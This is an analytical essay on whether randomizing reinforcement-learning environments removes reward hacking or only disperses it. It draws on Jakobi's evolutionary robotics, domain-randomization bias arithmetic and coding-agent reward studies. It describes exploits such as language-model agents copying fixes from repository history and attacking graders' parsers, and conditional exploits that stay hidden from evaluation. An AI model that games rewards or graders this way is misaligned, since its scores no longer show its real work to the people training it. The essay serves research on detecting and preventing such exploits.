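# Whether procedural variation and domain randomization remove environment exploits or only disperse them

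## What an environment exploit is and what randomization changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated workshop with a robot arm, or a software repository with a bug to fix. Its actions earn a numerical reward, and training changes the agent so that it earns more. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position to an end such as a finished race or a submitted fix, and its return is the total reward earned during the attempt. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action.

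An environment exploit is behaviour that earns reward through a defect of the environment without doing the intended task. Researchers also use the terms reward hacking and specification gaming. The training procedure works only on the reward, with no access to the task the designers had in mind, so if exploiting a defect earns more reward than doing the task, training will tend to produce an agent that exploits the defect.

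*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents, retells a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The researchers who trained the agent used the game's own score as the reward and assumed that a high score would mean a finished race. But the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and one lagoon had three targets close together that reappeared after each hit. The agent learned to circle there indefinitely. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

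The lagoon belongs to one particular track, so changing the track might remove the exploit. Dharna and colleagues think it unlikely that the agent would have learned to circle forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the lagoon had been missing. Two established techniques make such changes systematically. Procedural generation creates levels or tasks by algorithm, usually from a random seed. Domain randomization draws a simulator's parameters, such as friction, mass or surface colour, at random for each episode. Game developers wanted replayable games and less manual work, and roboticists wanted policies that survive the reality gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and on the real machine, so neither technique began as a defence against exploits. Risi and Togelius (2019), in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*,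 treat domain randomization as a simple form of procedural generation and describe the problem that both address in machine learning, which is that a policy may work only for one version of a task with one set of starting parameters.

Randomization can address an exploit that works on only one track. Many exploits work more widely, and whether randomization affects them depends on which part of the environment contains the defect.

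### Four parts of an environment

The environment is everything the agent interacts with in training, including whatever computes the reward. Dharna and colleagues divide exploits into those that use a flawed reward and those that use a badly constrained world, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the world define the task together. Dividing the environment by what changes between episodes shows the effect of randomization more clearly.

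A variant is one version of an environment, such as a single level, one set of physics parameters or one coding task. Its contents are the details specific to that version, like the position of the walls, the friction coefficient or the text of the bug report. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "context" for the seed or list of parameters that determines a variant. By its definition, the context can change between episodes but not within one.

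The generator is the program or probability distribution that produces the variants. Togelius, Kastbjerg and colleagues point out in *What is Procedural Content Generation?* that almost all game generators impose strong constraints, such as requiring a path from entrance to exit, and vary the contents only within them. They built a level generator for a clone of *Super Mario Bros* that puts a deadly gap in front of every newly raised stretch of ground and makes the gap as wide as the ground is high. Because this rule holds in every level, an agent could learn it instead of looking at the gap.

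Generators can also copy one mistake into many environments. Many coding environments for language models come from an automated process that collects reported issues and their later fixes from public repositories, then resets each repository to a date before the fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding models, describes a failure of this process in which the repository still holds history from after that date, and the agent can recover the solution from it. Every task that passes through the same faulty step may have the same leak, even though no two tasks are alike.

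The engine is the code that runs a variant by moving objects, resolving collisions and executing commands. Risi and Togelius define procedural generation as creating levels, quests, maps or characters, "not the game engine", but they count rules among the things an algorithm may generate, so the boundary can shift from one game to another. In robotics, the engine is a physics engine such as MuJoCo or Bullet. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, describe these engines as models with adjustable parameters, and list numerical solvers and models of friction and contact among the things that differ between them. Randomization can draw a new friction coefficient each time, but it leaves the equation that uses the coefficient, and the solver that steps it forward, as the programmers wrote them. Muratore and colleagues warn that a learner is "free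 to exploit the simulator", and mention agents in a hide-and-seek game that used the physics engine to their advantage.

The grader decides the reward. It may be a formula, a suite of software tests, a program that checks an answer, or another model that acts as judge. In CoastRunners it was the score counter. Kirk and colleagues observe that in transfer from simulator to robot, the context generally changes the dynamics, the observations and the starting states, but probably not the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers train a language model on tasks that a program can check. Each new task brings its own correct answer or its own tests, but the software around them tends to stay the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language-model agents that use tools and write files, which a scoring program then reads. It names a parser, a metadata file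 and a benchmark script as things an agent might discover and exploit.

The table shows the usual practice for each kind of randomization. Physics parameters count as contents because they belong to a single variant, while the code that uses them counts as part of the engine.

| | Contents of a variant | Generator | Engine | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level generation in games | Vary: layout, objects, starting positions, often colours and backgrounds | Fixed | Fixed | Usually fixed: one scoring rule for all levels |
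| Parameter randomization in simulators | Vary: mass, friction, delays, sensor noise, textures, lighting | Usually fixed: a chosen list of parameters and ranges | Fixed code, new parameter values | Usually fixed |
| Task generation for language models | Vary: problem text, files, correct answer | Fixed: the procedure that builds tasks | Usually fixed: tools and sandbox | Partly varies: new tests or answers, same scoring program |

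Every column has exceptions. Some methods widen the ranges of a simulator's parameters as training goes on, and some benchmarks vary the reward. Kirk and colleagues counted which features differ between variants in 55 benchmark environments: the starting state in 42, the observations in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19. The grader itself changes in fewer than 20, because a varying reward often means a new goal. The policy must be given some indication of that goal, but the same code can check whether the agent has reached a red door or a blue one.

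In CoastRunners, the lagoon is part of the contents. The engine makes targets reappear after a hit, and the grader wrongly counts hits for more than finishing. A generator of new tracks would change only the lagoon.

### Exploits that work once, everywhere, or by recognition

Exploits differ in how many variants they work in. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, define a measure of this for RLVR. If a checking program wrongly accepts an answer h on m(h) of N prompts, the universality of that leak is u(h) = m(h)/N. They call a leak universal if it works on every prompt (u = 1) and idiosyncratic if it works on only one (u = 1/N).

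The same measure applies to games and robots if "prompt" is replaced with "variant" and, where some variants are more common than others, the fraction is replaced with a probability. A variant-specific exploit works in one or a few variants, while a shared exploit works in all of them because the flaw is in something that nobody varied. Many of the exploits agents find will fall between the two, such as a trick that needs a lagoon when a fifth of all tracks have one.

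A conditional exploit is a policy that recognizes the current variant and uses the loophole that works there. Suppose a game has a hundred equally likely variants, each with a loophole that works only in that variant. An agent that always tries the same loophole profits in one episode out of a hundred, but an agent that can tell the variants apart and has learned all hundred loopholes profits every time, even though the variants share no flaw.

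An agent has time to work out which variant it is in, because designers usually draw the parameters once per episode and hold them constant until it ends. Whatever the agent learns in the first seconds stays true for the rest of the episode, and Kirk and colleagues allow a policy to use the whole history of the current episode to adapt as it goes. Designers could redraw the parameters at every time step, but Muratore and colleagues explain that they seldom do because the variance would rise drastically and the simulator would usually need rebuilding at each step. In their example, changing the sizes of stacked cubes makes the cubes either float apart or overlap, which produces movement with no physical cause. They also note that redrawing once per episode, though the most common choice, has no rigorous theoretical justification.

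How we classify an exploit can depend on how we describe it. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training language-model agents on mixed tasks, records models that copied a fix from a project's version history in one coding environment, from a folder of build products in another, and from a parallel source directory in a third. These are three tricks, each working in one environment, if we describe them by the files involved, but we could equally call them a single habit of looking for an existing copy of the answer. The difference matters because a trick tied to one folder stops working when the folder is removed, whereas a habit of searching can succeed in a variant the model has never seen.

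### Three possible results

Without randomization, training maximizes the expected return in one environment. With domain randomization it maximizes an average. In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, ξ for the parameters of the simulator, and J(θ, ξ) for the expected return of that policy in that simulator. The new objective is

J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from the distribution p(ξ).

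The average covers only the variants that p(ξ) produces, and points earned through an exploit count as much as points earned through skill. Training can then have three outcomes.

The exploit may disappear. If the boat gets a new track every episode and few tracks have a lagoon, a policy that looks for a lagoon and circles in it will earn nothing on most tracks, and racing may earn more reward on average. This requires that the exploit be narrow, that the agent find it hard to tell where the exploit works, and that the agent be able to learn the intended task. If the task is too hard to learn, training won't find a better policy to replace the exploit.

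The exploit may instead disperse into many tricks, each used where it works. The boat circles on tracks that have a cluster of targets, cuts through the barrier on tracks where it has a gap, and races normally on the rest. This conditional exploit may be harder to notice than the one in the original lagoon, because a designer who watches a handful of episodes might see only normal races.

In the remaining case, training moves to a flaw that all variants share. On every track, targets reappear and give points wherever the generator places them, so an agent could learn to shuttle between the two nearest targets from any starting point. Randomization may even make this more likely, because it lowers the average value of tricks that work on only some tracks without lowering the value of one that works on all of them.

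A single training run can produce more than one of these outcomes. The policy can lose some tricks, keep others for the variants where they work, and exploit a weakness in the grader in every variant.

### Why unseen variants cannot settle the matter

Researchers usually test an agent trained with randomization on variants it did not see in training. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), a suite of 16 games with generated levels, separates training levels from test levels to distinguish a learned skill from a memorized trajectory. The usual measure is the generalization gap, the average score on training variants minus the average score on unseen ones.

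A large gap shows that part of the training score depended on particulars of the training variants, as a memorized exploit would. A small gap is much harder to interpret. Suppose that a shared exploit earns 100 points in every variant the generator can produce. It averages 100 on both training and unseen variants, so the gap is zero. A policy that earns 100 points everywhere without an exploit gets the same results, and testing on a million more levels would not distinguish the two. Kirk and colleagues add that a policy that acts at random is also likely to have a gap of zero. Its low score makes it easy to identify, but the shared exploit scores high. The test detects a conditional exploit if the policy has memorized its training levels, but not if the policy recognizes types of level that the generator keeps producing.

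The same difficulty exists outside reinforcement learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a network that must tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. The network can therefore classify the pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. New pictures made in the same way preserve all three regularities, so they cannot reveal which rule the network uses, however many are used. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that systematic biases survive in very large and varied datasets.

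A test can tell the rules apart only if it breaks the regularity that the shortcut relies on. Pictures with random sizes would expose a network that counts pixels, but a network that uses position would still pass as long as the positions kept their pattern. For environments, this means changing something in the columns that the table marks as fixed, for example by running the policy in a different physics engine or on a real robot. This is difficult with generators that take only a seed. Kirk and colleagues object that such generators let the researcher control little besides the number of training variants, because no single factor can be held constant while another varies. They recommend environments that combine procedural generation with factors the researcher controls directly.

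Controlling the contents of an environment doesn't change its grader. If the flaw is in the grader, and the same grader scores the test, an agent that exploits the flaw will score just as high even in a thoroughly altered world. Someone has to judge the behaviour by other means, such as checking whether the boat crossed the finish line.

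## Why an exploit that fails from trial to trial stops paying

An exploit that depends on something that changes between episodes will work in some and fail in others, so an agent that does the task properly every time can outscore one that relies on the exploit. Nick Jakobi based a method for designing simulators on this idea. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), he argues that a simulator can be crude and partly false and still produce controllers that work on a real robot, as long as its designer makes the false parts unreliable.

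Jakobi worked in evolutionary robotics, which uses a search modelled on natural selection instead of reinforcement learning. The search starts from a population of random controllers, in his case small neural networks that turn sensor readings into motor commands. A computer tests each controller, gives it a score called its fitness, and makes new controllers by combining and randomly altering the better ones. Fitness corresponds to the return, and a test run, or trial, corresponds to an episode. Both methods favour whatever scores well, so the argument applies to reinforcement learning too.

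Running thousands of such tests on a real robot takes too long. Jakobi cites an experiment that needed 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot about 6 cm across. A simulator is much faster, but a controller evolved in simulation may depend on the simulator's errors.

### Real features and artefacts

Jakobi starts from the premise that every simulator models only some features of the world, and models those inaccurately. The designer first chooses a base set, the interactions between robot and surroundings that the intended behaviour needs, such as an infrared sensor's response to a nearby wall. The parts of the simulation that model these interactions are its base set aspects. The program also needs values for everything the designer did not model, and it fills those gaps arbitrarily. Jakobi calls the results implementation aspects. They have no counterpart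 in reality, but a controller can still come to depend on them.

A single reading can have both base set and implementation aspects. Suppose a designer knows that a sensor pointed in a certain direction reads somewhere between 0 and 13. The program must still return a particular value. Whether it returns 7 every time or spreads its values over the whole range, it adds a regularity that the real sensor may lack. The range is a base set aspect, and the pattern of values within it is an implementation aspect.

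A controller is base set exclusive if it depends only on the base set aspects, and base set robust if it can cope with the differences between those aspects and the real interactions they model. Jakobi argues that a controller with both properties will reliably do the task on the real robot, even if it moves differently than it did in simulation. Exclusivity matters most for exploits, because a controller that doesn't depend on any artefact can't be exploiting one. Robustness rules out a subtler kind of dependence, such as relying on a manoeuvre that works only if the wheels turn at exactly the modelled speed.

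The designer produces such controllers by varying both kinds of aspect at random from trial to trial, but by different amounts. Implementation aspects should vary so much that no controller can score reliably by using them. Base set aspects should vary only enough to cover the likely error in the model, which Jakobi thinks designers can usually estimate.

### What averaging does to an unreliable trick

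Each controller's fitness is its average score over several independent trials. A controller that depends on an artefact scores well only in trials where the artefact takes the right form, whereas one that depends on the base set scores well in all of them.

In Jakobi's first experiment, a robot drives down a corridor, passes a light on its left or right, and must turn towards that side at the end. A correct turn earns a bonus of 100 points. A controller that always turns left earns the bonus in about half the trials, so it averages 50 points, while a controller that remembers the light averages 100. The left-turner would look perfect half the time if each controller had only one trial, but the chance falls to 1 in 1,024 with ten independent trials. Jakobi's program also retested parents each time they bred, so a controller that had scored well by luck was more likely to lose its high score.

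In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey gave each controller only two trials. With so few trials and no noise in the simulator, evolution tended to produce "hit or miss" strategies, which scored extremely well or extremely badly depending on where the robot started. They expected more trials to help, though this would make runs longer.

Adding trials makes the estimate of an exploit's average score more accurate, but it doesn't change that average. The argument therefore also needs a limit on how much an exploit can score. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi tells designers to write a fitness test that gives the maximum score only to controllers that reliably perform the behaviour. The boat race in CoastRunners had no such limit. If a fifth of all tracks had a lagoon where circling scored six times as much as racing, a boat that circled there and scored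 nothing elsewhere would still average 1.2 times the score of a boat that raced on every track. Making an exploit unreliable lowers its average score, but selection works against it only when that average falls below the score for the intended behaviour.

### Noise that is the same in every trial

Jakobi warns against trying to make artefacts unreliable by adding random noise to everything at every moment. He bases this warning on a result from the 1995 experiments, in which he and his colleagues built a detailed simulator of the Khepera from measurements of the real robot and evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for driving towards a lamp. They used three noise levels: none, the level measured on the robot, and double the measured standard deviation. They ran each combination of task and noise level five times, for thirty runs in all. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot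 and scored by eye, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

The measured noise level gave the closest match in both tasks, with averages of 8 for obstacle avoidance and 7.8 for light-seeking. Without noise the averages were 6.2 and 5.6, and with doubled noise they were 6.8 and 5.4. One controller evolved without noise had learned to go round the room by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly that far, so it couldn't settle into the circuit, and it ran into objects because the network was blind on one side.

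The failure under doubled noise is more surprising. One light-seeking controller used a sensor on each side to drive the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were only just lit, and their signals were too weak to turn the wheels. In the simulator, the heavy noise occasionally pushed both signals over the threshold, and the robot moved forwards. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall. The controller scored 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation but 2 for the match with reality.

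The other four light-seekers evolved under doubled noise scored 6 or 7 for the match between simulated and real behaviour, so excess noise made this dependence possible but not inevitable. Jakobi and colleagues also stress that the match was a matter of degree, and that they never saw a controller whose real behaviour did not resemble its simulated behaviour at all. Still, the light-seeker's mechanism shows what was wrong with the noise. Its value changed unpredictably at every step, but its amount was the same in every trial, and a controller can rely on a constant amount of noise as easily as on a constant wall.

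A noisy reading is the true reading plus σε, where ε is a fresh random number at each time step and σ sets the size of the noise. The 1995 simulator varied ε and kept σ fixed. Jakobi later advised keeping realistic noise within each trial and changing σ between trials, along with everything else the designer varies. Under that scheme, the light-seeker would have stalled in front of the lamp whenever σ was small, and its average score would have fallen.

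Jakobi's argument is informal, but it gives a reason to redraw parameters once per episode, as modern methods that randomize a simulator's friction and masses usually do. If a value stays fixed throughout a trial and changes before the next, each trial separately tests whether the controller depends on that value.

### A T-maze built from two corridors

Jakobi tested the method on the Khepera with the light-and-turn task described above. The real maze was T-shaped, but the simulator contained no T-maze. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and two small look-up tables, and it modelled only the robot's movement, its infrared sensors' response to straight walls, and its light sensors' response to a bright lamp. The virtual robot drove down one corridor and passed the light. After a set distance, the program turned it ninety degrees and placed it in the middle of a second corridor, where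 it had to go left or right.

This works because the infrared sensors have a range of only about 8 cm, so a T-maze seems the same to the robot as a straight corridor everywhere except at the junction. A real robot about to turn there has the opening it came through behind it, but the simulated robot had a solid wall behind it. Jakobi treated the sensor readings from that stretch of wall as an artefact and randomized them from trial to trial. The table lists what the program randomized for each trial.

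| Feature | Values | Kind of aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the light | Left or right | Implementation |
| Width of the corridors | 13 to 23 cm | Implementation |
| Starting direction | Up to 22.5 degrees either side of straight ahead | Implementation |
| Length of the lit stretch | 2 to 12 cm | Implementation |
| Length of the first corridor | 40 to 60 cm | Implementation |
| Readings from the false back wall | Maximum, low or entirely random | Implementation |
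| Offset added to wheel speeds | −1 to +1 cm per second | Base set |
| Distance beyond which an infrared sensor reads zero | 7.1 to 10.1 in the simulator's distance units | Base set |
| Distance below which it reads its maximum | 4.1 to 6.1 in the same units | Base set |

Fitness was the average score over ten trials of 15 simulated seconds each. A trial's score was the distance travelled through the corridors plus the bonus for a correct turn. Evolution consistently produced networks that scored close to the maximum within about 1,000 generations. This took four hours of computing, whereas the same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months.

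Jakobi then loaded one of these networks onto the Khepera and ran sixty trials in a row, twenty in each of three mazes with corridors 11, 18 and 23 cm wide. The robot turned the correct way in all sixty, including those in the 11 cm corridor, which was noticeably narrower than any in the simulator.

### Triangles, squares and disco lights

The second experiment used vision, which is much harder to simulate. Sussex had a gantry robot, a motorized frame that moved a hanging camera like a small wheeled vehicle. The arena had black walls, with a white triangle and a white square on one long wall, and the robot had to go to the triangle.

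Other Sussex researchers had already evolved controllers for this task on the gantry. According to Jakobi, those controllers were about 80 percent reliable, but only under particular lighting, and they failed if someone opened the blinds. When the team hung up lamps that flashed at different frequencies, the controllers failed completely. Simulator error was not involved, because the controllers had evolved entirely in the real world. The lighting had never varied enough during evolution for dependence on it to reduce their fitness.

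Jakobi's simulator made very few assumptions about the light. A pixel that pointed at a black wall returned a value from 0 to 13, and one that pointed at a white shape returned 14 or 15. The simulator chose values within those ranges differently from trial to trial. In some trials each pixel changed at random over time, in others it changed as the robot turned, and in the rest all the pixels in a range shared one constant value. Pixels that pointed at the floor or ceiling could return anything from 0 to 15, so a controller gained nothing by using them. Jakobi also varied the tilt of the camera, the positions of the shapes' corners and the robot's momentum, because the real gantry had a warped mirror and loose drive belts. Each controller had eight trials, two from each of four starting positions, one with the triangle on the left and one with it on the right.

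After nearly 6,000 generations, Jakobi tested an evolved network on the gantry with the disco lights on. It reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. One failure happened while Jakobi was blocking the lights. In three others, the robot failed to lock on to the triangle on its first pass and ran out of time.

These are strong results for controllers evolved only in simulation, but they come from one network per task, and Jakobi reports no run of either simulator without the variation. The comparison with the earlier gantry controllers is also confounded, because he changed the type of network and the search procedure as well. The experiments show that controllers evolved under heavy variation can transfer very well, but the evidence that dependence on a constant artefact spoils transfer comes mostly from the 1995 failures.

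### What all the trials have in common

Jakobi's argument guarantees that a reliable controller is independent of an artefact only if the forms the artefact takes have nothing in common. He admits that this is hard to ensure in practice, and his T-maze shows why. Every simulated corridor was between 13 and 23 cm wide, so a controller could depend on the width being at least 13 cm, though not on its being 18 cm. Jakobi accordingly claims only that controllers had to be independent of where a value fell within its range.

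The jump from the first corridor to the second is a clearer example. In every trial the sensor readings changed abruptly when the program moved the robot, whereas in a real maze they change as the robot drives into the junction. Jakobi lists no variation in this jump. A controller could have used the sudden change as its signal to turn, and only the trials on the real robot showed that the tested controller did not need it.

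Jakobi argues that if an artefact varies enough, evolution will find a controller that ignores it much more easily than one that uses it reliably, so designers can be extremely confident of getting the one that ignores it. In a technical-report version of the paper, he adds that controllers only need to learn to ignore the artefact, so they don't have to meet every possible form of it and learn to deal with each in turn.

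But variation doesn't always teach a controller to ignore what varies. Jakobi lists the side of the light as an implementation aspect, yet the successful controller detected the side, remembered it and turned accordingly, because the light was visible and the right response earned points. This was the intended task, but a conditional exploit needs the same abilities. Jakobi's expectation that ignoring such aspects is easier is more plausible for a network of ten neurons than for a large one with a long memory.

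### Artefacts that the designer has not noticed

A designer has to notice an artefact before deliberately varying it. Jakobi says the hardest part of making implementation aspects unreliable is identifying them, because most arise by accident and can be subtle. In the earlier example, the designer would have to realize that having the sensor return 7 every time was a choice.

Jakobi is more optimistic elsewhere in the same paper. He retells the story of a military neural network that seemed to recognize tanks but had learned to tell morning photographs from afternoon ones, because all the pictures with tanks were taken in the morning. He claims that such a network could not evolve in a minimal simulation, his name for a simulator that models little beyond the base set. This would be true if the designer varied the light independently of the tanks. But a designer who missed the link between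 light and tanks in the photographs could just as easily build it into a simulator.

The same difficulty applies to code that has no obvious setting to randomize. For example, both of Jakobi's simulators moved the robot in steps of a tenth of a second in every trial. Training in several physics engines is one way to vary such details without listing them first.

In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton proposes adding noise to the controller, so that the designer doesn't have to choose what to vary in the simulator. Each time his program built a neural network from its genetic description, it added small random amounts to the connection strengths. Stanton evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb over a wall, always with the same friction, and then tested them with friction that changed at random. Controllers evolved with the added noise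 did as well as before, while those evolved without it did significantly worse. Stanton claims that the method is another way to achieve base set robustness, but he does not yet claim that it achieves exclusivity, and his evidence comes entirely from simulation. The method can be expected to do less for exclusivity because noise in the controller penalizes strategies that need precise execution but leaves the simulator's artefacts the same in every trial, so a trick that tolerates some imprecision can still use them.

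Jakobi's theory also assumes that the fitness function is correct, meaning that the controllers that reliably score well are exactly those that reliably do the task. His variation doesn't test this assumption. Suppose the T-maze program had measured distance by counting wheel turns. A robot driving in circles would then have earned distance points in every trial, however wide the corridor was and whichever side the light was on, without depending on any of the artefacts Jakobi varied.

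A designer can sometimes leave an artefact in every trial and make it harmless through the scoring. *Running Across the Reality Gap* describes a simulator for an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors, which Jakobi considered too complicated to model properly. In his simplified version, even a leg in the air helped to push the robot along, though less the higher it was. This rule is false in every trial, but to move fast under it, a controller has to lift the legs that are swinging the wrong way as high as it can, which good walking also requires. Jakobi reports perfect transfer to the real robot. The approach requires the designer to know about the false rule and work out what a controller would gain from it.

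### When the variation is too great

Jakobi warns that any search can cope with only so much randomness, and that beyond this limit no reliable controller will evolve, so a designer can't simply vary everything as widely as possible. Treating too many features as artefacts is also risky, because the remaining features may not be enough to do the task.

Jakobi ran into this limit himself in the gantry experiment. He first rebuilt the networks and search procedure that his colleagues had used on the real robot, to compare the two approaches directly. In his simulator, they repeatedly failed to produce a reliable controller. He concluded that those networks could not become robust enough for so much uncertainty, and he replaced them with a type that could grow during evolution.

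Such a failure also leaves exploits without a better competitor. In the T-maze, the search replaces a controller that always turns left only if it finds one that remembers the light.

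## The arithmetic of training on more variants

When the number of trials is finite, an exploit that works only occasionally can still score well by chance. Training makes this worse because it searches through a huge number of policies and keeps whichever has the highest average. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, study this effect in robots trained on randomly drawn physics parameters and call it the simulation optimization bias. More variants usually reduce this bias and never increase it, but they do nothing about a flaw that every variant contains.

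### Why the best training score is too high

J(θ) is the return that policy θ would average over every variant the generator can produce. Training can't compute this average exactly, so it draws n variants ξ₁, …, ξₙ and maximizes the average over those:

Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) · [ J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ) ]

The simulation optimization bias is the expected value of the best sample average, minus the best true average:

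bₙ = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ)

Both maxima run over all the policies that training could produce, and the expectation runs over the random draw of variants. (Muratore's group first gave the name to a close relative of this quantity, the optimality gap, which comes up below.)

A constructed example illustrates the size of the bias. Policy A uses no loophole and scores 10 in every variant. Policy B relies on a loophole that exists in one variant in 50, where it scores 30, and it scores 0 elsewhere. B's true average is 0.6, so the best true average is A's 10. A single training variant has a 2 percent chance of containing the loophole, which would raise the best score from 10 to 30. The expected best score is therefore 10.4, and the bias is 0.4.

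With two variants, B averages 15 if one has the loophole and 30 if both do, and the bias falls to about 0.20. With three, a single loophole gives B an average of 10, which ties with A. B beats A only if at least two variants have the loophole, and the bias is about 0.01.

The bias can't be negative. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that E[f(X)] is at least f(E[X]) for any convex function f, because taking a maximum is convex. In any draw, the highest sample average is at least as high as the sample average of the policy with the best true average. That policy's sample average equals its true average in expectation, so the expected highest sample average is at least the best true average. Hobbs and Hepenstal, whom Muratore and colleagues credit, had already proved a result of this kind for linear programs, where errors in the estimated coefficients make the optimum look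 better than it is.

The bias also can't grow with n. Suppose training has n + 1 variants. Leaving out each one in turn gives n + 1 sets of n variants, and a policy's average score over all the variants is the mean of its average scores over these sets. Choosing the best policy for each set separately would score at least as well as using one policy for all of them. The expected best score with n + 1 variants is therefore no higher than with n.

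The bias may stay the same for a while, though. In the example, a fourth variant leaves it unchanged at 0.01192, and a fifth lowers it to about 0.008.

Training can also pick the exploit more often even as the bias falls. With one variant, B wins in 2 percent of draws. With two, it wins in almost 4 percent, because there are two chances to draw the loophole and drawing it once is still enough for B to beat A. The expected loss in true return rises from 0.19 to 0.37, even though the bias halves. The results improve only with a third variant, when B wins in about 0.12 percent of draws if ties go to A.

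### Deciding when there are enough variants

A designer doesn't know the true averages and can't calculate the bias this way. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much better a trained policy could have been. For a candidate policy θc, the optimality gap is

G(θc) = max J(θ) − J(θc)

The SPOTA algorithm trains a candidate on a set of randomly drawn simulators. It then draws several fresh sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate's parameters. The candidate and each reference run in every simulator in that reference's set, with the same random seeds, so they face the same starting positions and sensor noise. The difference in their returns estimates the gap.

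A reference sometimes does worse than the candidate because reinforcement learning may find only a local optimum. The algorithm counts these negative differences as zero, then resamples the differences many times to compute an upper confidence bound on their mean. If the bound is above the designer's threshold, the algorithm increases the number of simulators, for instance by doubling it, and trains again. Otherwise it stops and returns the candidate.

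The comparison is designed to favor the references over the candidate, since each reference trained on the simulators used for the comparison. On average, the estimated gap is therefore at least as large as the true gap, but only if the references are the best policies for their simulators. If the search repeatedly misses a better policy, that failure can make the estimated gap small.

SPOTA deals well with a lucky exploit. If B wins the first round, references trained on fresh variants will nearly always be A, so the estimated gap will be close to 10 points and the algorithm will draw more variants.

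The 2018 experiments used a simulated robot that had to balance a ball at the centre of a plate, and compared SPOTA with a classical controller and two other learning methods. In a later review, Muratore and colleagues report that policies trained with SPOTA transferred directly to the physical machine in two experiments. This is good evidence that heavy randomization and a sensible stopping rule can be enough for some tasks. But the probabilistic guarantee holds only if the target comes from the same distribution as the training simulators, and a real machine may not. Muratore and colleagues also report notable differences when they moved policies between two physics engines, Vortex and Bullet, even though the simulations involved only rigid bodies.

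### A policy that exploits every variant

Adding a third policy to the constructed example shows what the stopping rule misses. Policy C uses a flaw present in every variant and scores 14 in all of them, but it is worth only 2 on the intended task. Policy B does nothing useful, so it is worth 0 on that task.

| Policy | Score where B's loophole exists | Score in all other variants | Average over all variants | Worth on the intended task |
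|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B, variant-specific exploit | 30 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C, shared exploit | 14 | 14 | 14 | 2 |

Training only on the variant with B's loophole selects B, while training on the whole distribution selects C. Randomization has removed B's exploit, the only one it could remove. The designer gets a policy worth 2 instead of 0, but a policy worth 10 was also available.

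C's score overstates its worth by 12 points whether training uses one variant or a million. The simulation optimization bias looks excellent, however. The best true average is now 14, which B is less likely to beat by luck, so the bias is 0.32 with one variant, about 0.05 with two and 0.007 with three.

With a threshold below 4, SPOTA would reject the honest policy, A, and keep training until it had the exploit, C. When A is the candidate, the references converge on C, which scores 4 points higher in every ordinary variant. When C is the candidate, the references are almost always C as well, so the gap is close to zero and the algorithm stops.

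### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Write W(θ) for what a policy is worth on the intended task, in the setting where people will use it and in the same units as the score. The amount by which a training score overstates a policy's worth then splits into two parts:

Ĵₙ(θ) − W(θ) = [ Ĵₙ(θ) − J(θ) ] + [ J(θ) − W(θ) ]

The first bracket is the sampling error, which arises because training used only n variants. For a policy fixed in advance, it averages zero and its typical size is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the policy's score across variants. B has a σ of 4.2, so its sampling error is typically about 0.42 with a hundred variants and 0.04 with ten thousand.

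The second bracket, which doesn't contain n, is the shared error. It is 12 for C. Because it is an average over all variants, B also contributes 0.6. A conditional exploit can have a very large shared error even though no single flaw appears in every variant.

Training on more variants removes luck from the comparison between policies. The remaining differences in score come from skill and from errors the variants share, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect the more skilled policy to score higher.

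Even the sampling error doesn't always go away. The σ/√n rule applies to a policy chosen before the variants are drawn, but training chooses the policy after seeing them. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) explains the same distinction in a related problem, fitting simulator parameters to data. The ordinary law of large numbers makes the error small for each fixed choice of parameters, but a method that picks the best choice needs the largest error over all choices to become small.

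This can fail if the policy can memorize loopholes. Suppose instead that there are infinitely many variants, each with its own loophole worth 30 points, and that a policy with unlimited memory can store the loophole of every variant it trains on. It will score 30 in training however many variants it trains on. On a new variant it has no stored loophole, so it plays honestly and scores 10. If no policy can score more than 10 on unseen variants, the bias is 20 for every n.

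Real policies have limited memory, which greatly reduces the bias. If training can choose among only K policies and returns lie between 0 and R, the bias from training on n variants is at most R · √(ln K / 2n). Because the bound depends on the logarithm of K, squaring K only doubles the number of variants needed for the same bound. With a million policies, returns up to 30 and a thousand variants, the bound is about 2.5 points. A generator that produces a fresh variant for every episode keeps increasing n as training continues.

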